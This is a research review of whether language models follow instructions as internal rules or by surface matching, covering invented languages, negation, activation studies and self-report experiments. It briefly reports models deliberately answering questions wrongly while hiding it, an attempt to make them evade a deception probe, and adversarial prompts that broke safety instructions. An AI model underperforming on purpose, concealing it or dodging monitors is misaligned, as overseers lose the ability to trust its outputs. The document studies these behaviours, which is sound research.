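If a model maintains a style by drawing on its own earlier text, one slip could have lasting effects, because the slip becomes part of that text. An exploratory analysis of 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct offers weak evidence about how a model stops following an instruction. Fourteen dialogues began with an instruction never to use contractions, and the other twelve tested safety instructions with adversarial prompts. The researcher recorded activations in all 80 layers at every fifth turn from turn 5 to turn 30.

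The model broke its instruction in 21 dialogues, most often around turn 10, and the change looked abrupt in 20 of them. All twelve safety dialogues failed, so only nine of the failures involved contractions. The model followed the instruction throughout the other five contraction dialogues. It is hard to tell whether the changes were abrupt, because the measurements were five turns apart and a change that took four turns would look like a jump.

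Activations at two layers predicted with 85.7% accuracy whether a dialogue would eventually fail. That is 12 out of 14, which suggests that the figure covers only the contraction dialogues. With 80 layers and so few cases, some layers would probably predict well by chance. The researcher also reports that failed dialogues of both kinds had similar activations, and suggests that this is a general signature of breaking instructions. Heo and colleagues found no general signal when they tried to predict compliance with unfamiliar types of instruction. The similarity could also reflect other things that the failed dialogues had in common.

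A sudden change is compatible with both explanations. A lasting state might stop influencing the output at some point, or a first "don't" might make later contractions more likely until they became normal. The analysis included no interventions, but a researcher could help separate the two explanations by changing the first "don't" back to "do not" and letting the conversation continue. If the model then avoided contractions for many more turns, the first "don't" would have been causing the later ones. If contractions soon returned, the instruction had probably lost its influence before the first "don't".

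## Rules that ordinary text does not contain

French, formal English and fixed-width prose are all common in training text, so a model that has begun a response in one of these styles has plenty of familiar text to draw on. On a familiar task, the model may hardly need the instruction, which is why some older models did as well with misleading prompts as with proper ones. An invented rule removes most of this help. If a user describes a language in which every clause contains an extra verb, familiar word sequences can't supply the answer and often favour a wrong one, so a model that relies only on surface matching should fail.

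Success is also much less likely to be luck. A model that guesses between A and B in the A/B prompt is right half the time, but it will almost never write a particular string of unfamiliar symbols by accident.

### Invented languages without example answers

Zimmerman and colleagues wrote prompts that explain an invented language in English but never show a correct answer. They tested five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning ("thinking"), an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, and the base version of Llama 3 70B. For each rule, they collected 50 outputs per setting, spread over three wordings of the prompt, though one story prompt had only two wordings because of a copying error. OpenAI's model is GPT-4o in the preprint's text but GPT-4 in its table of models.

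The rules fall into three families. The story prompts supply rare letter pairs and ask for a story in ordinary English or in a language built from those pairs. The double-verb prompts ask for English stories in which every verb has an irrelevant second verb beside it, ending in "-qw". The translation prompts define a small vocabulary and grammar and ask for two short sentences.

To check for memorised answers, the researchers searched eight large collections of training text for key phrases from the prompts and answers. They found neither translation answer. They also used a program that predicts the next token by looking up matching sequences in those collections, and it almost never predicted any part of the right answers. Memorisation is therefore very unlikely, though still possible for models with undisclosed training data. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to have retained a fragment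 of one rule weeks after the researchers had tried it.

### Two translation rules

One translation rule uses only digits and punctuation marks in its answers. The model has to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The prompt spells out the numbers as words, so the answer shares almost no characters with the instructions. The first sentence works as follows:

| English | Code | Explanation |
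|---|---|---|
| Her | 354 | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive |
| mother's | 756 | 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female, 6 marks possession on other words |
| cat | 8 | 8 is "cat" |
| was happy | 95! | 9 is "to be", 5 marks the past tense, ! marks a positive emotion |
| Full stop | - | A dash ends the sentence |

With a 0 for each space, the first sentence becomes 354075608095!- and the second becomes 3408607095#-. The digit 5 appears three times in the first sentence, meaning "female" twice and "past" once, so a model can't always treat it as the same word.

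The other translation rule keeps ordinary letters. The model translates from one invented language into another, and both use the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" for tense. The ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language but the future in the second, where "-jx" marks the past. The source sentence means that Mary spoke to her mother, and its verb is "gjyqazkqw". The right translation is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary", in which "pxmqiMary" means roughly "she-before-Mary". If the model copied the verb unchanged, the translation would mean that Mary will speak to her mother.

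With thinking enabled, Qwen occasionally produced exact matches to the answer keys. Other attempts were wrong in consistent ways. In one double-verb story, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly". It added an unrelated verb, as the prompt required, but attached the ending "qw" to "loved", the verb that carried the meaning. It made the same error throughout the story. This looks more like a misapplied rule than ordinary English with noise added.

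### Results by model

The table gives the median for each setting. The story columns show the share of the output's letter pairs that came from the rare list. The verb columns show how similar in meaning the marked verb was to the nearest other verb. In the first version, the prompt described the extra verb as irrelevant, and in the second it also said that the two verbs should be unrelated. The similarities for the second version are converted from the performance scores in the preprint. The last column shows how closely the output resembled the answer in the digit language. The maximum is 1 for both the verb columns and the last column.

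| Model | Rare pairs, English story | Rare pairs, invented language | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "unrelated" | Digit language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.06 or less |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama 3 base | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0 |

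Llama was the only setting in which the output didn't reliably depend on whether the prompt asked for the rare pairs or only showed them. In its most extreme runs, rare pairs made up 67% of the output when the prompt asked for the invented language and 62% when it asked for English. Copying from the prompt could explain both figures.

The story result is weaker than it looks from the large percentages, because the prompt supplies the building blocks. A shuffled copy of the list would score very highly without telling any story. The task also doesn't require models to apply an unfamiliar grammar.

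The double-verb result is harder to attribute to copying. The prompt doesn't supply the verbs, and verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings. When the prompt described the extra verb only as irrelevant, models tended to choose near-synonyms. When the prompt required an unrelated verb, the similarity between the two verbs fell sharply in all five settings. The models evidently responded to a relation between meanings, although they marked fewer verbs correctly under the stricter instruction. Llama sometimes put "-qw" on nouns and adverbs and then fell into a loop.

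In the translation between two invented languages, every setting came closer to the answer than random strings did. A model could do this just by repeating the source sentence, which already contains "Mary" and both verb roots. Repeating the source gives no such advantage in the digit language, where OLMo and Llama showed no detectable success, and GPT-4o and Qwen without thinking did only slightly better than random strings.

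### What the existence claim covers

Zimmerman and colleagues aim to show that some models can sometimes follow a rule that familiar text disfavours, not that models usually do. The exact translations support this claim well, because a model would not arrive at 354075608095!- from patterns of which tokens tend to occur together.

But the clearest successes came when models reasoned in writing. The same Qwen model scored 0.65 on the digit language with thinking and at most 0.06 without it. As with the A/B prompt, success after written reasoning is weaker evidence about internal states, because the model can write down that "her" is 3, then 5, then 4, and copy the result later.

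The experiments also measured only outputs, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers did not alter any internal state. They used several wordings but have not yet analysed whether failures depended on the wording. That analysis would be relevant to the criterion that paraphrases share a state.

A model can score low on the digit language without missing the rule altogether. The language has about 17 separate requirements, and a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole translation right only 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42). Qwen also sometimes used its entire limit of 4,096 tokens on reasoning before it reached an answer. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, so these failures don't establish what current models can't do.

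These results refute only the strongest form of the surface view. The translations are consistent with a more moderate form, in which a model can learn patterns such as "replace each word with its code".

### Prompts that already break one of the rules

Another way to test a model on unfamiliar text is to start it on a sequence that its training data could not contain. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one of these languages, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in "aabb".

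They trained small models from scratch on such strings and then gave them the beginning "bbaab". This breaks the rule about order, and nothing the model adds can fix that. The model can still satisfy the rule about equal numbers by adding one a, to give "bbaaba". A model that learned the two rules separately should be able to follow one after the other has been broken. If it learned only a combined routine, such as "write some a's and then as many b's", it has no clear way to continue.

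The table shows how often the model satisfied the rule it could still obey. "Ordinary prompts" are beginnings that break no rule. The last column gives the best result among four other kinds of network, including older recurrent ones.

| Language | Chance, broken prompts | Transformer, ordinary prompts | Transformer, broken prompts | Best other network, broken prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50% | 39% | 45% | 86% |
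| b's before a's, even number of a's | 50% | 16% | 7% | 100% |
| a's before b's, equal numbers | 15% | 100% | 66% | 44% |
| a's, then b's, then c's, equal numbers | 0.3% | 100% | 19% | 12% |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired and nested | 13% | 97% | 98% | 69% |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired only | 13% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The transformer failed the first two languages even on ordinary prompts, so we can learn little about extrapolation from those rows. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it struggles to tell odd numbers from even ones. The most informative rows are for the two languages that require equal numbers of each letter. The transformer was perfect on ordinary prompts in both, but when it had to extrapolate, it kept the numbers equal in 66% of cases with two letters and 19% with three. Perfect performance on familiar cases therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the rules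 separately.

The chance level of 15% is also too low a baseline for the two-letter language. A simple linear model that always stopped immediately scored 27.5%, because some of the broken prompts already had equal numbers of the two letters. The transformer's 66% is still well above this, but Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, scored only 30%. The high scores on brackets may reflect a fairly local pattern, since the broken prompts leave just one square bracket to close. The researchers also report the highest accuracies reached, which makes every network look better.

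During training on the two-letter language, the transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to match their numbers. The researchers interpret this as a preference for simpler rules, and propose that an ideal learner would continue a broken prompt according to the simplest explanation that fits its training data. This theory describes what a learner should do, and no computer could run it exactly. In a small pilot study, people also found these tasks difficult and did worse than the transformer on the two-letter language.

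These models received no written instructions, so the experiment is about rules that a model infers during training. Researchers could adapt it to the A/B prompt by supplying A, A, B, A, B. This sequence breaks the alternation at the second symbol, but the model could still stop after six symbols and make the last one unexpected. If it did, its handling of length and ending would not depend on the alternation being intact.

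### Recalling a rule without applying it

A model may describe a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, argue that this is common because training text contains many rules and many examples but seldom connects the two step by step. They cite a finding that leading models of the time added poorly once numbers had more than 20 digits. This is roughly what we would expect from surface matching, since many textbooks explain addition but sums that long are rare.

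Researchers built 88 tasks, each with a rule that applies to inputs of any length. Most came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. One task is to add up a number's digits repeatedly until one digit remains, so 248 becomes 14 and then 5. The prompt includes the rule, usually as a short Python program. During training, the model learns to quote each line before carrying it out and to record how the variables change.

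In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained a model on 76 of the tasks, then gave it a small amount of training on one of the other 12. The model learned from short inputs, up to length 5 in the published comparison, and had to handle inputs up to length 30. They report that models trained this way did significantly better on the new task than models trained on that task alone. After the first stage, a few examples in the prompt could also be enough for the new task.

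Something about following rules transfers between tasks, but it may be narrower than the paper's title implies. The tasks share loops and conditions, as the researchers point out, and 66 of the 76 training tasks and 8 of the 12 test tasks came from LeetCode. The model could have learned a general method for tracing short programs. That ability would be useful and abstract, but it wouldn't necessarily help with instructions like "end unexpectedly" or "reply formally", which nobody can execute line by line. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model could hold the rule internally, because it quotes each line just before using it.

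### Finding "not" and finding what it covers

Many meta-instructions are prohibitions, such as "do not repeat yourself". To follow them in general, a model has to recognise the negation and work out which part of the sentence it applies to. People can do this with new combinations of words, an ability that philosophers and linguists call systematicity. For example, someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat".

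Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both steps on sentences from online reviews. They gave two small models, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, ten examples of each task and no written instruction. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation is "not" and it covers "call customer service often". The models had to show in four formats which words the negation covered.

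| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the covered part | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around it | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give only its last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Label every token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

A system that had identified the covered part should be able to give its last word easily. Qwen3-4B was right at least about 70% of the time when it copied or bracketed the whole part, but only a third of the time when it had to give the last word. Surface matching predicts this dependence on format. However, the examples may also have left the task unclear. In the sentence about customer service, "often" is the last word of both the covered part and the whole sentence, so a model could reasonably have inferred the wrong task. A written instruction would remove that ambiguity.

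Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors and task vectors and inserted them into prompts without examples. On sentences the models could handle with ten examples, the best vectors for finding the negation restored about 90% of GPT-J's performance and 80% of Qwen's. The best vectors for identifying what the negation covered restored between 0% and 50%. A model that represents only where the negation is could detect that an instruction forbids something without determining what. This might be related to a finding by Stolfo and colleagues, whose vectors for excluding a word made that word more likely. The connection is speculative because the negation study tested how models analyse sentences, not whether they obey prohibitions.

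### Familiar fragments in new combinations

A defender of the surface view can accept every success described here. No known training text contains the answer in the digit language, but many texts contain codebooks, ciphers, grammar exercises and worked substitutions. A model might have learned each operation separately from such texts and then combined them, so that only the combination is new.

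Some of the evidence fits this reply. Zimmerman and colleagues found that, in most settings, models scored lower on the invented-language story, which has one main requirement, than on the double-verb stories, which have two or three. Only the double-verb stories let models keep using English. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different measures, but familiar forms seem to matter more than the number of requirements.

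Zimmerman and colleagues agree that models have seen many instructions paired with solutions. They reply that learning to follow some instructions doesn't enable a system to follow any instruction, so it must still represent what a new one requires. This is partly persuasive, because something has to select the right fragments and put them in order, and only the prompt contains the information needed to do that. But the selection could still rely on learned associations between certain phrases and certain operations.

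If a prompt swapped the digits assigned to "cat" and "father" and a model adjusted its answer correctly, the model would have to be using the codes in the prompt. That result would not rule out the fragment explanation, though, because looking up words in a key is itself a familiar operation.

A better test would vary how familiar the operations are. Researchers could invent two rules with the same number of steps and equally unfamiliar outputs, but build one from common operations, such as adding a past-tense ending to a verb, and the other from rare ones, such as adding that ending to the object of the sentence. If models assemble answers from learned fragments, they should do much worse on the second rule. If they did about equally well on both, across paraphrases and without written reasoning, the familiarity of the fragments could not explain their success. It is hard to establish which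 operations are rare in trillions of tokens of text, so the test would be most convincing in a model trained on a corpus the researchers control.

Even then, equal accuracy would not show which internal state produced the answers. In the task of translating between invented languages, a researcher could replace the activations for "-jx marks the past" with those for "-kz marks the past". If every past-tense verb in the answer changed its ending, including verbs with newly invented roots, and the word order stayed the same, the model would have a state that represents that part of the rule. This would count as tracking the rule even if the model had learned about verb endings from thousands of ordinary grammar exercises.

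## Instructions that leave no trace in the text, and what models report about their own rules

If a user asks a model to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, a correct copy looks the same whether or not the model thinks about them, so any effect of that instruction has to be in the activations. Such requests are a useful test because the model can't infer the instruction from the text it has already written, as it might if asked to write in French or in a formal style.

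Researchers have also trained models on examples of a rule and then asked the models to state it. A correct answer is evidence about the rule that doesn't depend on whether the output obeys it. However, the answer and the behaviour it describes may have different causes.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models to copy a sentence and write nothing else. The prompt also told the model either to think or not to think about an unrelated word while writing.

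To measure how strongly a model represented the word, Lindsey built a concept vector. For "aquariums", this was the residual stream just before the model's answer to "Tell me about aquariums", minus the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then compared this vector, v, with the activation h at each token of the copied sentence:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

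Every model represented the word above the baseline after "think" and less strongly after "don't think", but in most models it stayed above the baseline in both cases. The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the final layers. Within a sentence, the word's representation spiked at some tokens, with no obvious pattern.

This experiment tests criterion (b), that the state differs between rules whose text so far is identical, more strictly than the word-to-word tasks do, because the correct outputs here are identical through the last token. But Lindsey measured a representation of aquariums, which the instruction evidently affects, and didn't identify a state that represents the instruction "do not think about this" itself. Lindsey also didn't alter any state in this experiment, so it provides no evidence on criterion (c).

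Lindsey tested whether positive and negative wording alone could explain the gap. Pairs such as "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none. Promising a reward or a punishment "if you think about aquariums" had nearly the same effect as the direct instructions, but the effect was much weaker or absent when the condition was "if I think about aquariums". The activations therefore depend on what the model is asked to do, not only on the words in the prompt.

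### Why the word stays active after "don't think"

Lindsey suggests that some attention heads probably carry information from all earlier tokens to later ones without much selection, so any word in the prompt leaves a trace. The instruction may then tag certain tokens as more or less worth attending to. Under this account, "don't think about aquariums" weakens the trace of "aquariums" but never removes it. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed for requests to talk about a topic, and that requests to think about one also use it.

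This is speculation, but it would also fit Stolfo and colleagues' finding that vectors for excluding a word made that word more likely.

A 2026 replication found the same gap in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. To compare models, the researchers divided each word's gap at the layer where it was largest by the gap's standard deviation across 50 sentences. They saw no clear trend with size in Qwen or Gemma, although each family contained only a few models. Lindsey had reported larger gaps in older and less capable Claude models, but those comparisons used raw gaps, whose scale may differ between models.

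The researchers argue that an effect present in such a small model is unlikely to require self-monitoring, and they favour the tagging explanation. This seems reasonable, but they didn't examine the attention heads either, so the explanation remains untested.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation fell to the baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Lindsey compares the second case to a motor impulse, as if the model were on the verge of saying the word. Some of the open models also kept the word active in the final layer, but the Qwen and Gemma models still assigned a high probability to the correct copy under both instructions, so if this is an impulse, it is too weak to affect the copying much.

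This control may not extend far beyond named words. In another test, two of the Qwen models followed instructions to answer some questions wrongly and hide that they were doing so. The researchers had trained a linear probe to detect deception from the models' activations, and telling the models to suppress the signal didn't make the probe less effective.

### Doing arithmetic while copying a sentence

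Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran similar experiments on newer Claude models with a different measure, which they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activation at token t would affect the final activation at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

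J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. Averaging over many texts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in any one context.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers. In others, the top words included "fruit", "thinking" and "focused". In the last few layers, the top entry was the next fragment of "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in later layers and "seven" in still later ones.

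Tagging alone can't explain these results. Attention heads could carry the word "aquariums" from the prompt to the copied sentence, but neither "orange" nor "seven" was in the prompt. The model had to select an example or do the arithmetic while producing unrelated text. Tagging might still determine whether it did either.

Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials in which the model thought of something from a category, did arithmetic or counted the characters in a line. They told the model to focus on the task, told it to ignore the task, or gave no such instruction. Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared in the lens. When the model was told to focus, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to rise with model size. When the model was told to ignore the task, the target appeared much less often, but still more often than with no instruction.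 They compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than people given no instruction.

Comparing against no instruction overstates the model's control, because mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The difference between "focus" and "ignore" is better evidence, since both instructions name the concept. That difference also depended on phrasing, with "Don't think about X" suppressing the concept less than the milder instructions to ignore it.

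The rise with model size may not contradict the replication on open models, because the two results come from different measures. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a concept vector their lens detects typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, so a model could get better at controlling that part without visibly changing the cosine similarity for the whole vector. In the replication, similar "focus" and "ignore" prompts gave no more control over cosine similarity than "think" and "don't think".

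Another of their experiments bears on whether a model can state a rule it uses. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top ten words. When the question asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three points in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical property in both cases, but the property's name became available only when the question asked for it. A model might likewise follow a rule without having it in a form it can report.

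### The model that spelled HELLO

*A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a post on an online forum, describes a version of GPT-4o trained on ten responses whose lines began with H, E, L, L and O. No example mentioned the pattern. The model learned to answer ordinary questions this way. When a user began a new conversation by asking what was special about its responses, it sometimes wrote as its second line, "Every line starts with the next letter in 'Hello.'"

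A model that has written all five lines could infer the pattern from its own text, but this one named it after writing only a line beginning with H and the start of a line beginning with E. However, the post doesn't report how often the model did this, and the user's question began with the word "hello". Without that greeting, the model named the pattern on the third line at the earliest, after H, E and L had appeared. Few common words begin with those letters, so the model quite possibly guessed.

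To test how much the greeting could explain, a commenter on the same post greeted an untuned GPT-4o with "howdy" and told it to watch the first letter of each line in its response. The model's lines spelled HOWDY, and it named the word on the fifth line. In another informal test, an untuned GPT-4o received the start of a similar answer, up to the word "Every", and wrote next that each sentence began with the next letter of the alphabet. Describing a pattern of initial letters therefore doesn't require special training.

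The training seems to have helped, because the post's author reports that the untuned model never guessed HELLO when given the same system message. With less common words, the models at first failed to learn the acrostics from 250 examples. A higher learning rate solved that problem, but the models still hadn't named any of these words by the author's last update.

### Describing a trained behaviour

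Betley and colleagues studied this ability more systematically in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, never on descriptions of it, and found that the models could often describe it when asked. One model, trained to choose risky lotteries over safe ones, described itself as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings with open models. They trained one model to make risky choices, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without saying the word itself. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted how often the answers correctly described the training.

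| Trained behaviour | Model | Larger adapter | Smallest adapter | Steering vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Game, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Game, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 68% | 56% | 61% |

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The smallest adapter changed a single weight matrix W in one layer by BA, where B is a column of numbers and A is a row. Apart from a constant scaling factor, its effect on an input x is

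ΔWx = B(Ax)

Since Ax is a single number, this adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, B, so it is not very surprising that a steering vector could reproduce its effect. The more interesting result is that such a small change, learned from examples of the behaviour, was enough for the model to describe that behaviour.

The main results don't include the rates for untrained models, and some of the questions offered only two answers. A test of whether vectors transfer between behaviours provides a partial control. Vectors from the risk setting produced correct self-descriptions on 18–22% of the questions about code, and vectors from the code setting did so on 10–11% of the questions about risk. The vectors for the two behaviours were also nearly perpendicular, and removing what they had in common made little difference. The reports therefore depend on the particular training and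 don't seem to come from a general ability to describe oneself, which fits the view that models have many partial mechanisms.

A single vector that affects both the behaviour and the report does not by itself establish a shared internal state, because a vector that made the concept of risk more prominent everywhere would have the same effect. The model would then prefer the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked whether it preferred risk or safety, without representing any fact about its own choices.

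Lindsey describes another result that such a broad push would not easily explain. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and the model could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of its choices. Because the weights were arbitrary, promoting one concept wouldn't be enough to produce the right numbers.

### Following a rule without being able to state it

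Even an accurate self-report may not come from the state that drives the behaviour. Lindsey uses "grounding" for the requirement that a self-report depend causally on the state it describes. Training could have taught the HELLO model two separate associations, one between ordinary questions and lines whose first letters spell "hello", and another between questions about its style and the word "hello". Nobody has altered the model's activations to see whether the pattern and the description change together.

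Models can also apply a rule but fail to state it. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models strings of five words or numbers labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained "lizard". The models had to label a new string and, in a separate task, state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues also tested altered strings, for example with the target word misspelled, to check whether a model was using something close to the intended rule. The table covers the three rules that each model applied best.

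| Model | Label ordinary strings | Label altered strings | Choose the rule from two options | State the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13B) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

They then trained GPT-3 further on labelled strings until it was over 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. It stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten.

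GPT-3 may have learned some rules only approximately. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of altered string out of training, the model's accuracy on that kind exceeded 90% for as few as three of the ten rules. The grading allowed for this by accepting a different rule if it matched the model's behaviour. GPT-3 is an old base model, so its failure to describe the rules may reflect a weak ability to explain anything. Later models might do much better, but the result shows that a model can apply a simple rule fairly reliably and still be unable to describe it.

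GPT-4's success is ambiguous for a different reason. The labelled strings were in the prompt, so the model could have inferred the rule from them without drawing on the process that produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues accept that stating the rule correctly is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

A model can also state the right rule and then break it. Hermes-4 did this in Camassa and Shiller's scripted conversations, and the models' predictions of whether they would obey were poor evidence of self-knowledge. A model's report is therefore unreliable evidence of whether it tracks a rule, whether the report suggests that it does or that it doesn't.

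### The failed replication on Llama 3.1

One published failure to reproduce Lindsey's work concerns a separate experiment, so it isn't evidence against the results on "think" and "don't think". In that experiment, Lindsey added a concept vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing anything that revealed the concept.

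The replication used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and had no successes in 400 trials with an injected concept and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. The model wrote coherently but didn't name the concept when the vector was weak, and it named the concept but mostly produced nonsense when the vector was strong. The researcher tested only two concepts, "love" and text in capitals, and ran the model at reduced numerical precision, which could have disrupted the effect.

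The researcher supplied the concept directly, so the test didn't measure whether Llama can form a representation when instructed to. The Tulu 3 models, which also derive from Llama 3.1, did represent a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The replication also didn't test whether Llama could describe a rule it had learned in training, so it isn't evidence for or against Betley and colleagues' results.

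## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

Asking a model how it follows "end unexpectedly" can't settle the question, so researchers need conditions in which rule tracking and surface matching would produce different results. They should state the results each would produce before running the test. The five protocols below are proposals, though earlier studies contain parts of most of them, and a study of a different task shows how strong the evidence can be.

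### Two ways to keep track of reordered objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models to report the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. For example, if the order starts as 123, swapping positions 2 and 3 gives 132, moving the last item to the front then gives 213, and swapping positions 1 and 2 returns it to 123. Each training sequence had 100 rearrangements.

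Models that did this task well seemed to use one of two algorithms. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, doubling the group size at each layer. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2⁷ is 128.

Other models started with a shortcut, computing whether the whole series of rearrangements amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. This property, called parity, is easy to compute by counting the rearrangements that are themselves odd. With three objects, it rules out three of the six possible orders. These models then used a doubling procedure to choose among the remaining three.

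To tell these algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what each would look like under several kinds of measurement. Their main test used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on the altered sequence, replaced the activations of all tokens up to a chosen position with those from the original, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer:

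restoration = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A restoration of 1 means the patch fully recovered the original preference, and 0 means it had no effect. In a doubling algorithm, information about the first rearrangement reaches later and later tokens, so the stretch of tokens researchers have to replace grows exponentially with depth.

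Sorting the pairs by parity separated the two kinds of model. Both showed the exponential pattern when the two final orders had the same parity, but only the models without the shortcut showed it when the parities differed. In the models with the shortcut, parity had reached the end of the sequence by about layers 3 to 5, and replacing the earlier tokens in later layers left the prediction with the wrong parity.

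Other measurements agreed with this division:

| Measurement | Models without the shortcut | Models with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear probe can read parity | The last layer or nowhere | Early layers onwards |
| Sequence length at which accuracy drops | The same for parity and full order | Longer for parity |
| Progress during training | Parity and order improve together | Parity comes first |
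| Highest score for a head that favours odd rearrangements (three objects) | 3% | 90% |

Li, Guo and Andreas also influenced which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended not to use the shortcut, but first training them on parity led them to use it.

The paper describes these signatures as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm. The result may also depend on how the task is written. When the task used written instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", a pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the shortcut and one without pretraining didn't, the reverse of the usual tendency with symbols. Even the models with the shortcut tracked the order of the objects, so a model can have both a shortcut and a latent state. A model that follows "end unexpectedly" could have both too.

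### Crossing the rule with the surface form

This protocol varies the rule while keeping the visible text the same, and tests each rule with different wording and symbols. Researchers would measure the probability that the next symbol breaks the alternation, counting only the two symbols already in use.

The table gives illustrative predictions, not results. Each instruction asks for six items. "Word habit" means a learned tendency to break a pattern whenever "unexpectedly" appears nearby.

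| Instruction | Already written | Rule tracking | Word habit | Pattern continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | A, B, A, B, A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Alternate, but end unexpectedly | A, B, A, B, A | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Alternate, but spoil the pattern at the last item | A, B, A, B, A | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Alternate, and do not end unexpectedly | A, B, A, B, A | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Alternate, but end unexpectedly | A, B, A | 5% | 95% | 5% |
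| Alternate, but end unexpectedly | red, blue, red, blue, red | 95% | 5–95% | 5% |

The original A/B task corresponds to the second row, where rule tracking and the word habit predict the same answer. They predict different answers in the next three rows. Colours are less decisive because the word habit might extend to them too.

For each surface form s, the effect of the instruction is the change in log-odds:

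D_s = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the probability of a break after an instruction to end unexpectedly, and p₀ is the probability of a break after the plain instruction "alternate". If p₁ is 95% and p₀ is 5%, D_s is about 5.9. If the model tracks the rule, the effect should be large across paraphrases and symbols, though not necessarily identical.

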